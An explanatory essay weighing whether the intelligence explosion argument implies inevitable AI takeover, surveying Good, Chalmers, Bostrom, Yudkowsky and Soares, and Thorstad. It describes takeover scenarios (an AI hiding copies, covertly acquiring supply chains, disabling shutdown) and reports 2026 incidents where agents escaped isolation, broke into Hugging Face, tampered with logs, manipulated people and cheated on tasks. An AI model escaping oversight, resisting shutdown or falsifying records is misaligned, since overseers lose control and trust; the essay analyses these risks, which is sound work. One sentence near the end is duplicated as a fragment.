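# Does the intelligence explosion argument show that AI takeover is inevitable?

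## What the argument claims, and what "inevitable" could mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which help more with the next ones, so that years of progress happen in months or less. Some writers expect this process to end in an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control of human affairs against human wishes, and some of them call that outcome inevitable. People using AI to seize power would be a different outcome. The claim that an explosion will happen is separate from the claim that it will end in takeover, and the best-known argument for the explosion contains very little about takeover.

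### Good's argument

That argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965) opens *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defines this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man ...". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argues that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) reprints this central passage in *Technological Singularity*.

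In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills in a step that Good skipped. If people designed the first such machine, it is within the range of what people can design. Because the machine designs better than any person, it can go beyond that range and design something better than itself. The same holds for its successor. If each machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

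Good applied the word "unquestionably" only to the step from the machine to the explosion. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. He had also used "unquestionably" three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), where he wrote that once people could teach a machine its own construction and ask it for a better design, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". In a note he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever moved before, which does not imply unlimited speed. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 but conceded that he might be wrong. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling exists, which means likely but not certain.

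Good's premise is that the machine *could* design a better one, but an explosion also requires the improvements to keep coming quickly. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, a machine might go on improving itself indefinitely and still slow down. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) single out Good's sentence for this reason in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their models, the explosion may not happen if ideas get harder to find or if some input other than intelligence limits self-improvement.

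Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, observes that writers who quote the passage usually drop this clause, and Chalmers's quotation stops just before it. The clause qualifies the benefit, not the explosion. Machines could race ahead of people without being docile, but people might then no longer be in charge. Good did not claim to know how to keep the machine under control, since he expected it to supply the instructions.

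So in 1965 Good left open whether people would keep control of the machines. He had done the same in a 1959 report, quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), which said the result might be "a Utopia" or the extermination of the human race. Turing had been blunter in 1951, when he wrote that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Good came round to that view late in life. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among his papers, he suspected that "survival" in the opening line of his 1965 paper should read "extinction", and he thought international competition would make it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over. That is a claim about how nations behave, and it would need defending even if everything he wrote about machines designing machines were true.

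### How developers build AI systems today

Good imagined a machine that learns its own design and produces a better one. Designing a better AI system in 2026 looks rather different, and later disputes depend on the details of that work.

A leading AI model is a neural network, a huge collection of numbers that together determine the system's output for any input. Developers set those numbers through training rather than by hand. They choose a structure for the network, gather data, and run a procedure in which the network attempts a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and the procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the attempt. After a huge number of repetitions, the network becomes good at the task. In later rounds, the model practices on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. A frontier training run can take three months or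 more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

Developers can get a better model by using more computing hardware ("compute"), by finding more or better data, or by improving the algorithms, the structures and procedures that turn compute and data into a capable system. Better algorithms can substitute for a lot of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut by a factor of 700 the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, at predicting text.

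Finding those algorithms takes experiments. A researcher tries an idea on a small model, then has to judge whether any gain will carry over to a full-size one, and often it doesn't. Experiments also use compute, so a company with good ideas but few chips can still get stuck. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, describes its own operations in *When AI builds itself*, which divides the work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next).

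Compute also matters for Good's argument because a company can run as many copies of a finished model as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reach expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, one leading developer's existing hardware could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. Chan and colleagues also explain that current debate centers on software because a company can put an improved model to work on the next one almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and construction.

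### Competing definitions

Good's successors have used his vocabulary loosely, especially the term "recursive self-improvement". Researchers at METR, an organization that tests what advanced AI systems can do, found that some people apply the term whenever a model's abilities help to make better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development that runs with no people involved. Anthropic uses it in this last sense, for a system that can design and develop its own successor autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore agree on all the facts.

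Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes two versions of recursive self-improvement. In the "maximalist" version, a system designs its own successor, and in the "more prosaic" one, AI companies see a compounding speedup in their productivity (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, instead distinguishes AI systems replacing human researchers from a single system rewriting itself while keeping its memories and goals. Popular accounts often picture a system rewriting itself, but Good's argument only needs AI systems to replace human researchers.

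"Intelligence explosion" varies just as much:

| Source | What counts as an intelligence explosion |
| --- | --- |
| Good | Machines design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind |
| Chan and colleagues | AI-driven progress compresses years of advances into months or less |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time |

The last of these is a mathematical idealization, and the worry about losing control doesn't depend on it being literally true. Some other descriptions include the takeover itself. The philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the singularity hypothesis, describes it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) as growth that continues until "human destiny is firmly in control of artificial agents". Under that wording, an explosion leads to takeover by definition.

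From here on, "recursive self-improvement" means AI systems helping to design better AI systems, which in turn help more, whether or not people still do part of the work. "Intelligence explosion" has the meaning Chan and colleagues give it. A "software intelligence explosion" comes from better algorithms, data and methods while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. "Self-sustaining acceleration", a term from Cunningham and colleagues, means progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or hardware.

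### From self-improvement to takeover

Chalmers restated Good's argument as a list of premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person. The second is that soon afterward there will be AI more intelligent than any person. The third is that soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The conclusion is only that this last kind of system, a superintelligence, will exist. Neither the premises nor the conclusion is about who would govern whom afterward, and Chalmers lists both an end to poverty and an end to the human race among the possible results.

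Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the "most disturbing consequences" of his own idea. He thought people could no more keep such a machine as their tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can keep people as theirs. But people, unlike rabbits, would design and train the machine and decide whether to switch it on. These differences may not help, though showing that requires further argument. The route from self-improvement to takeover has five steps.

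1. AI systems can do AI research. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 its model averaged about a threefold speedup. By April 2026 a newer one reached about 52-fold, on a task where a skilled person needs four to eight hours to get to fourfold.
2. Developers let them do it. In March 2026, by Chan and colleagues' account, AI systems carried out 1% of Anthropic's research and development work on their own, with people supervising only at a high level. By August the figure was 26%. Better models made that possible, but people also had to hand over the work.
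3. The returns sustain the acceleration. Better computer chips run better chip-design tools, which help engineers to design better chips. That loop has turned for decades without running away, and Thorstad points out that chipmakers had to pour in ever more research effort to keep up the pace. The AI loop would have to do better.
4. The result confers decisive power. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. Power over the physical world may come more slowly: however fast an AI system designs a vaccine, somebody has to manufacture it and give it to one person after another.
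5. The systems seek control, and nobody stops them. In 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work on hacking tests in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This is plainly behavior outside the assignment. It is a good deal less than an attempt at lasting control of human affairs.

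The argument shows that takeover is inevitable only if every link in the chain is close to certain. If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have only about a 33% chance of holding (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The 80% is just an illustration, and someone who thinks that many developers will get many tries may want much higher numbers. A broken link would defeat the argument from the intelligence explosion, but not other arguments for takeover. For example, if the third link breaks and progress never runs away, AI systems might still gain control by some slower route.

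### Three grades of inevitability

People who call takeover inevitable mean different things. Unconditional inevitability is the claim that takeover will happen whatever people do. Good's 1998 note reads that way. Vinge came close when he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that this would hold even if every government in the world feared it, because forbidding an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first. But he was writing about the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence rather than takeover, and he added that "we are the initiators", free to set the initial conditions and so make some outcomes less harmful than others.

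Conditional inevitability is the claim that takeover will happen if someone builds self-improving AI and allows it to run. Someone can be certain of this and still regard the future as open, because that condition might never be met. Contingency is the claim that even with self-improving AI, the outcome depends on unsettled facts and choices. Anthropic takes roughly this position. It calls full recursive self-improvement "not inevitable" and says that what happens next depends on whether the present trend continues and on "what we choose to do if it does". A company that builds such systems has obvious reasons to prefer that answer, though those reasons don't show that the answer is wrong.

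One workable course of action that avoids takeover is enough to refute the unconditional claim. Never building self-improving AI would qualify, if people could keep to it, but it would not refute the conditional claim. To do that, a critic has to show that self-improving AI could run while people stay in control. If the conditional claim is true, people should not build self-improving AI, but advising them is pointless if takeover will happen whatever they do.

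The conditional claim easily becomes an unconditional one if we add that somebody is bound to build such an AI. That is a separate premise, and it needs evidence about companies and governments. It is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic or by competitive pressure and leaves people little choice.

### Why physical determinism does not help

Determinism is the view that every event follows from earlier events by the laws of nature. If it is true, the future has only one possible course, and either takeover or its absence was always going to happen. But we cannot tell from determinism alone which one it is.

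Determinism also doesn't make human choices ineffective. If an official reads an alarming test result and orders a company to halt a training run, that order has causes in a deterministic universe, including the test result, the official's education and the state of the official's brain that morning. But the order still stops the run, which would otherwise have continued. To say that takeover will come "whatever people do" is to say that it would come even if people acted differently. Determinism gives no reason to believe that, because human decisions are among the causes of what happens.

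Chalmers's paper combines the two ideas easily. He treats the brain as a machine, a system of law-governed parts, and uses that premise to argue that people will be able to build artificial intelligence. He also qualifies every step of the argument with "absent defeaters", and his defeaters include disinclination and active prevention as well as disasters such as nuclear war. People might decide that a superintelligence would be bad and block the research leading to it. Chalmers does not think that considerations internal to artificial intelligence can rule this out, although one might argue on other grounds about how likely it is.

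## The view that takeover follows once self-improvement runs

Chalmers allowed that people might block the research. The best-known arguments about what happens if nobody does come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI; Nate Soares, MIRI's president; and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher formerly at Oxford. Their arguments mostly overlap, but their conclusions differ considerably in strength, and the most recent version hardly depends on an intelligence explosion.

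### Yudkowsky against Hanson in 2008

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. They called this "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves its own tools in private, uses the better tools to improve them again, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. As a real example that came close, he gave Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could show an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson asked why a small team of AI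 minds should do any better.

Yudkowsky thought that "recursivity", together with the way earlier wins make later ones easier, explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's team didn't. Recursivity was his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work or changes its own structure. Engelbart's tools made his engineers somewhat more productive, but they didn't change the brains that did the inventing, whereas an AI that improves AI does change the thing that does the inventing.

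He also thought steady progress at a speed people can follow was unlikely, because it would require returns that diminish at almost exactly the right rate. When improvements feed back into the improver, either each one yields too little to produce the next and the process peters out, or each yields more than enough and the process accelerates. Yudkowsky later recast this as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which people can try to measure.

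An AI could also extend its lead by seizing computers. Several companies can use the same good design at once, but an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

In 2008, Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion to give one AI enormous power, but he thought the AI would take control against human wishes only if its builders also got its final aims wrong. Hanson had listed factors that help one competitor dominate the rest under the heading "Friendliness Factors", and Yudkowsky objected to the heading. He wrote that a mind more powerful than any other could be "quite Friendly" if it did not run around killing people or telling them what to do. Its behavior would depend on its final aims, and he was then researching how to get those aims right.

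### Bostrom's default outcome

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that builders could easily get a superintelligence's goals wrong. The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), finds three theses behind the chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?" The first is that the first superintelligence could use its head start to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) had defended in an earlier paper. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system's goals need not be ones that people would recognize as sensible or kind. The third is instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such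 as acquiring resources.

On this view, the first superintelligence may be able to do what it likes, its goals may have nothing to do with people, and it will probably want things people are using.

Orthogonality means that sufficient intelligence does not guarantee good aims, but it leaves open whether developers will supply them. A first mover that *could* dominate everyone might have aims that give it no reason to. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the book's central claim as the view that an explosion is "a serious possibility" and that existential catastrophe is a "plausible" default outcome of one. A default is what happens unless somebody changes it, and Bostrom spends much of the second half of the book on ways to change it.

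Readers have often taken Bostrom to claim more than he does. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski said in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his site Idle Words, that Bostrom makes a case for an explosion that is "both dangerous and inevitable given a set of modest assumptions". This summary leaves out Bostrom's qualifiers, "plausible" and "possibility".

### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is that if any company or group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die (quoted in The Decoder, *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*).

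They start from the claim that the human range of intelligence is narrow. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the book's website, compares human brains with those of chimpanzees. Both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and people have no extra "engineering" module that would explain why they can go to the moon and chimpanzees can't. The main difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. If a difference of that kind explains such a large gap in ability, they argue, then the gap between an average person and a genius is tiny, and there is no reason to expect machines to stop within it. Yudkowsky mocks the assumption that the human range is wide in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a story about a small-town chess player who sorts the members of his local club into tiers and puts himself in the top one.

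*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's general statement of its position, whose co-authors include Yudkowsky and Soares, makes the same point with Go. It notes that in about a year, programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest, and spent almost no time at the level of the best people. Go is a favorable case because a program can play itself millions of times and learn at once who won, and nobody can practice running a war or a pharmaceutical company that way. But the example shows that progress does not naturally stop at the top of the human range.

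Developers can also make AI systems much larger, whereas nobody can make a human brain four times larger. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion, more than a thousand times as many. Once a system is finished, developers can copy it, which is the basis of Chan and colleagues' figure of millions of researchers, and run it on faster chips.

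On this view, once self-improvement runs, an AI's lead compounds, as in the 2008 version of the argument. The hostile review *Yudkowsky and Soares’ Book Is Empty* quotes the book on the "possibility and indeed an expectation" of an intelligence explosion.

The last part of the argument concerns the system's aims, and the argument depends mostly on this part. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training leaves a system with aims that nobody chose and nobody can read off. In *Instrumental Convergence*, also on the book's website, they imagine an AI that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things". The AI has no wish to harm anyone, but keeping people alive and free is not the best way to get any of those things. It could get nearly all of them more easily if it had more resources, no rivals and no risk of being switched off. Because people can build rivals and switch it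 off, the AI removes their ability to do either.

They say that the "almost" in "almost any goal" is important. They accept that a superintelligence that cared deeply about people is possible and would not pose this kind of danger, but they deny that anyone knows how to make one. The thesis therefore mentions current techniques, and a real advance in shaping the aims of AI systems would make it irrelevant without making it false.

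Reviewers have mostly found the early parts of this argument stronger than the later ones. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* grants that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no particular preference for human happiness would be "game over", but finds the book's defense of its other assumptions too brief. A review in Lawfare identifies three questions the book doesn't settle: how hard it is to align an AI system with human interests, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

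### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* Yudkowsky and Soares answer the common objection that nobody can know a superintelligence would win because nobody can know what it would do. They use the example of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. A novice playing Stockfish can't predict its moves, since that would take a player at least as good as Stockfish, but can still predict that it will win. By the same reasoning, as an AI gets smarter, it becomes easier to foresee that it will achieve its goals, even though its particular actions become harder to foresee.

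Chess ratings quantify this. On the Elo scale, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score about 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimates a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, rated 2853, which implies that titotal's own rating is about 1100. Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3549, so the same formula gives titotal less than a one in a million chance against it, although such estimates are crude when the gap is large.

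The chess analogy is right that you can know an outcome without knowing the path to it. But in chess, that confidence comes from ratings, which summarize huge numbers of games that people and programs have already played. There is no such record for contests between a superintelligence and humanity. The prediction also relies on several features of chess that the world lacks.

Chess has fixed rules and an equal start, unlike a contest between people and an AI. When titotal removed Stockfish's queen at the beginning, titotal won the first three games and lost only one of ten. A big enough material advantage beats an enormous advantage in skill, and people would start with all the factories, power stations and armies. The result may overstate the value of material, because Stockfish picks moves as if its opponent will reply well and so doesn't set the traps that would catch a weak player. A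 program that modeled its opponent would do better. Yudkowsky and Soares would also dispute that the AI has to play from the inferior position. They expect it to avoid alarming anyone, hide copies of itself, and hire people who don't know about each other for small, innocent-looking jobs, until it has its own supply chains. It would challenge people openly only after it had gained the material advantage. Whether it could get that far unnoticed depends on security and the physical world, which chess can't tell us about.

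The rules of chess also leave out luck and hidden information, so skill has its full effect. One commenter on titotal's experiment, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, thought that life is so far beyond human ability that even a small edge in intelligence would probably be decisive. Another answered that the world is chaotic, and that a much smarter person still can't forecast the weather a year ahead any better than a fool can, so intelligence might help only on average and over a long time. Breaking into a computer network seems to fit the first view better and forecasting an economy the second, and a takeover would involve some of each. The stronger side also doesn't need to be good at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a position that Stockfish misjudges, though any competent person can see it is a draw, and the program still beats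 people.

In chess, we also know that the two sides' aims conflict, because programmers built Stockfish to win and its opponent wants it to lose. An AI's aim is unknown and might not conflict with ours. Supporters of the view reply that they don't need to know the aim, because almost any aim would require the AI to acquire resources. The chess argument therefore depends on this further claim, known as instrumental convergence. By itself, it shows only that a superintelligence would achieve its aim.

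Chess pits the AI against a single opponent, but adding more human players would not help much. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* says its writer would bet a life's savings on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game in under a day, against all the world's grandmasters working together. Outside chess, people might have other AIs on their side. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a world with several superintelligences that keep one another in check, and reply that these would form a coalition and refuse to share resources with any newcomer. That is a good answer if none of the superintelligences cares about people, but if one does, the coalition already has a member on people's side.

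Finally, nobody has to play Stockfish. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this difference entirely, because refusing to play is exactly what they recommend.

### What grade of inevitability they assert

They are therefore making a conditional claim, that if somebody builds superintelligence by present methods, everyone dies. The last of the five key points in Bensinger and colleagues' statement is that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky calls for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. A moratorium would be pointless if takeover were coming whatever people did.

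Critics still read the book as an unconditional claim. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in Reason, Chilson (2026) attributes to it the view that AI research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines" and that these machines will inevitably kill everyone. The second part is a fair summary, but the first goes beyond the book's title, which begins with "if".

The authors have given critics some excuse, though. In the New York Times profile *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), Yudkowsky tells the reporter that there is a 99.5% chance that AI will kill him. LeadingAge Ohio's *Some believe computers will terminate all of us* reprints a WIRED interview in which both authors, asked whether they expected to die because of a superintelligence, answered "yeah" and "yup". If superintelligence is the only way for AI to kill everyone, an overall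 chance of 99.5% requires at least a 99.5% chance that somebody builds it and at least a 99.5% chance that it is then fatal. So the figure includes a forecast about governments and companies that is as confident as Yudkowsky's claims about machines, and the argument about machines does not support that forecast.

Predicting that people won't stop is different from claiming that stopping wouldn't work. A doctor may be almost sure that a patient will keep smoking and still have good reason to say that quitting would help. People do confuse the two, and a reader who decides that nothing can be done has concluded the opposite of what the authors want.

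On Betz's reconstruction, Bostrom holds that catastrophe is a plausible default. This is weaker than the claim that takeover is inevitable once self-improvement runs, and it allows that people could build superintelligence and survive. In 2008, Yudkowsky also allowed for this, because he thought a winning AI might have good aims. By 2025, his view of how an intelligence explosion would work had changed far less than his view of whether anyone would manage to choose those aims.

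### Whether the case needs an explosion

On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares call rapid recursive self-improvement "decently likely" but irrelevant to their conclusion. Their argument requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether that takes months or decades. The blogger Scott Alexander leaves the explosion out of his summary of the case, which I'd Rather Be Writing quotes in its *Book review If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. He writes that developers don't know how to give AI specific goals, AI is getting smarter, and at some point it may replace people as people replaced chimpanzees.

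Proving that AI progress will never run away would break the third of the five links in the argument that began with Good, but it would not answer Yudkowsky and Soares. Proving that it will run away would not establish their conclusion either, because the explosion is not what makes an AI's aims wrong.

They do care about speed, because it affects how much warning people will get. They compare the possible turning point to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one more and runs away if it leads to slightly more than one, though the individual neutrons look the same in both cases. An AI that can build a better AI might cross a similar threshold. They don't claim to know where it is, and suggest that the missing piece might equally be long-term memory or something nobody has thought of. The comparison shows that smooth progress can have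 an abrupt result, but finding out whether AI research is anywhere near such a threshold requires measurement.

The claim that speed makes no difference to the outcome seems too strong. Asterisk's review *More Was Possible* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book for barely explaining why an explosion is likely, and says its policy proposals depend on one specific account of how the danger will arise. On a slow path, developers would have years to study systems capable enough to misbehave but too weak to take over, and could correct the problems they found. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would help, because a method that works on a system that can't overpower its makers may fail on the first one that can, and there would be no second try. They may be right, but their argument needs the premise that nothing people could learn in the extra time would carry over, which is harder to defend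 for a thirty-year transition than for a thirty-day one.

### How they read 2025 and 2026

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, September 2026) reviews the year since the book came out. In their telling, AI agents began in 2025 to take over software tasks that last for hours. By March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability equal to a nation-state's in a model called Mythos, and in April it announced a project to head off the resulting security crisis. In May agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI, and by July they were breaking into other companies (the Hugging Face affair). In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien emphasize how late the public heard of it. OpenAI gave its first account at the end of July, and in August the events proved to have been much worse than the initial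 announcements implied.

They also discuss the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of a series of secret AI "civilizations" that started, ended and restarted over the summer. In his account, the agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and chose leaders, and some sacrificed themselves for others.

These events support one part of the book's case rather well. Nobody at OpenAI asked for any of this, as one would expect if training gives systems aims their developers didn't choose. The events also count against the hope that developers would notice early and tell everyone. They provide much less evidence about whether a system would win a contest with humanity, since these agents were not superintelligent. Yudkowsky and his co-authors don't consider the question settled either. The post opens "in celebration of still being alive and fighting", and they are giving away a thousand copies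 of the book because they want more people to help.

Bostrom has been struck by the same progress. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, reports him as saying "It's all happening now" and that the world appears to be on the way to AI as intelligent as people. But he also thinks advanced AI could eventually help raise average life expectancy to between 1,200 and 1,400 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026). This figure is theoretical, and it assumes that superintelligence arrives and that people survive to benefit from it.

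## The view that an intelligence explosion is itself unlikely

The argument that began with Good depends on an intelligence explosion, though Yudkowsky and Soares's does not. Some critics challenge this premise, Thorstad in the most detail. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level, but he questions how fast its intelligence would grow after that.

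### The hypothesis Thorstad attacks

The singularity hypothesis, as Thorstad states it, holds that the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, which would be a fundamental break in human history.

Thorstad thinks that even exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by a constant percentage each year, is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. Most accounts therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate keeps rising and the quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

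Real quantities can follow such a curve for a while. A well-known model from 1960 fitted one to world population and projected an infinite number of people by 2026. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. So defenders of the hypothesis have to show that fast growth would continue through many factors of ten, not just that AI is improving quickly now.

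This claim requires much more than an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. If a company made five years' progress in five months and then stalled, they would count that as an explosion, and Thorstad's arguments would hardly count against it.

### His reasons for doubt

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later one takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. AI systems doing research might do better than people in one respect, because they can hold more knowledge at once. But he argues that new ideas would still get harder to find, whoever does the research.

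That is right, but a fleet that grows fast enough can land more fish every day even as each fish gets harder to catch. If better AI means far more AI researchers, progress could speed up even though each researcher finds less. Whether it would depends on the sizes of these two effects, which we can't learn from the fishing comparison.

It also matters whether copies of an AI researcher would add as much as new human colleagues. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, defend the singularity hypothesis in *Rebooting the singularity*, and a reader challenged them on this point online. The reply was to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker candidates. The reader accepted this for a few copies but thought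 that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory". Developers could vary the copies' training and assignments, which should help, but the objection gets stronger as the number of copies grows into the millions.

Thorstad's next reason is bottlenecks. If a share *p* of a job can go *s* times faster and the rest can't speed up, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If *p* is nine-tenths, the job can never go more than ten times faster, however large *s* is. In AI research, the slow part might be waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck could halt an explosion, which seems too strong because a tenfold speedup would still fit ten years of research into one. The formula also treats the slow share as fixed, but better researchers might learn more from each experiment and so need fewer.

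There are also good reasons to expect hardware progress to slow. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten atoms across, more current risks overheating them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits are a weaker objection to a software intelligence explosion, which by definition uses existing chips. Chalmers accepts that physics limits intelligence at some point but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought people close to that limit.

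Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power produce small increases in intelligence. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

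The chess and Go results weaken the intelligence explosion argument less than they appear to, because a steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, though that doesn't make the program exponentially more intelligent. Chalmers had noticed the general difficulty that for any measure of intelligence on which the explosion argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. For takeover, the useful measure is what a system can do to the world, and neither transistor counts nor Elo ratings track that very closely.

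Finally, Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who expect an intelligence explosion. He considers sustained growth this fast improbable from the start, so believing in it requires strong evidence. He called the hypothesis's growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in his 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the version published in 2024, a milder criticism that more evidence could answer.

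and the version that Thorstad published in 2024 calls them "undersupported", a milder charge that more evidence could answer.

Someone who says an explosion is certain has a much heavier burden of proof than someone who says it deserves precautions. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, agrees that nobody has examined the assumptions behind the singularity in detail, but says that such a large risk merits discussion even if its probability is very low.

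Weaker claims about an intelligence explosion also need less support. AI & Humanity Lab's *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* assesses the philosophical criticism and grants that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but maintains that recursive self-improvement could still change what AI systems can do quickly, and by enough to matter for safety. *Rebooting the singularity* likewise argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is far easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying. This seems the best reply to Thorstad, because a system needn't be a thousand times more intelligent than a person to defeat safeguards that its developers built for last year's model. But a modest jump makes takeover possible at most, so it doesn't support the claim that takeover is inevitable.

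### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers's argument for an explosion relies on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that system can design one 10% better than any that people could design, and so on. After 49 steps, the latest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as people.

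The result changes if the returns diminish. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Each system improves on the last, but the gains compound to no more than about 21% in total. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he adds that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion.

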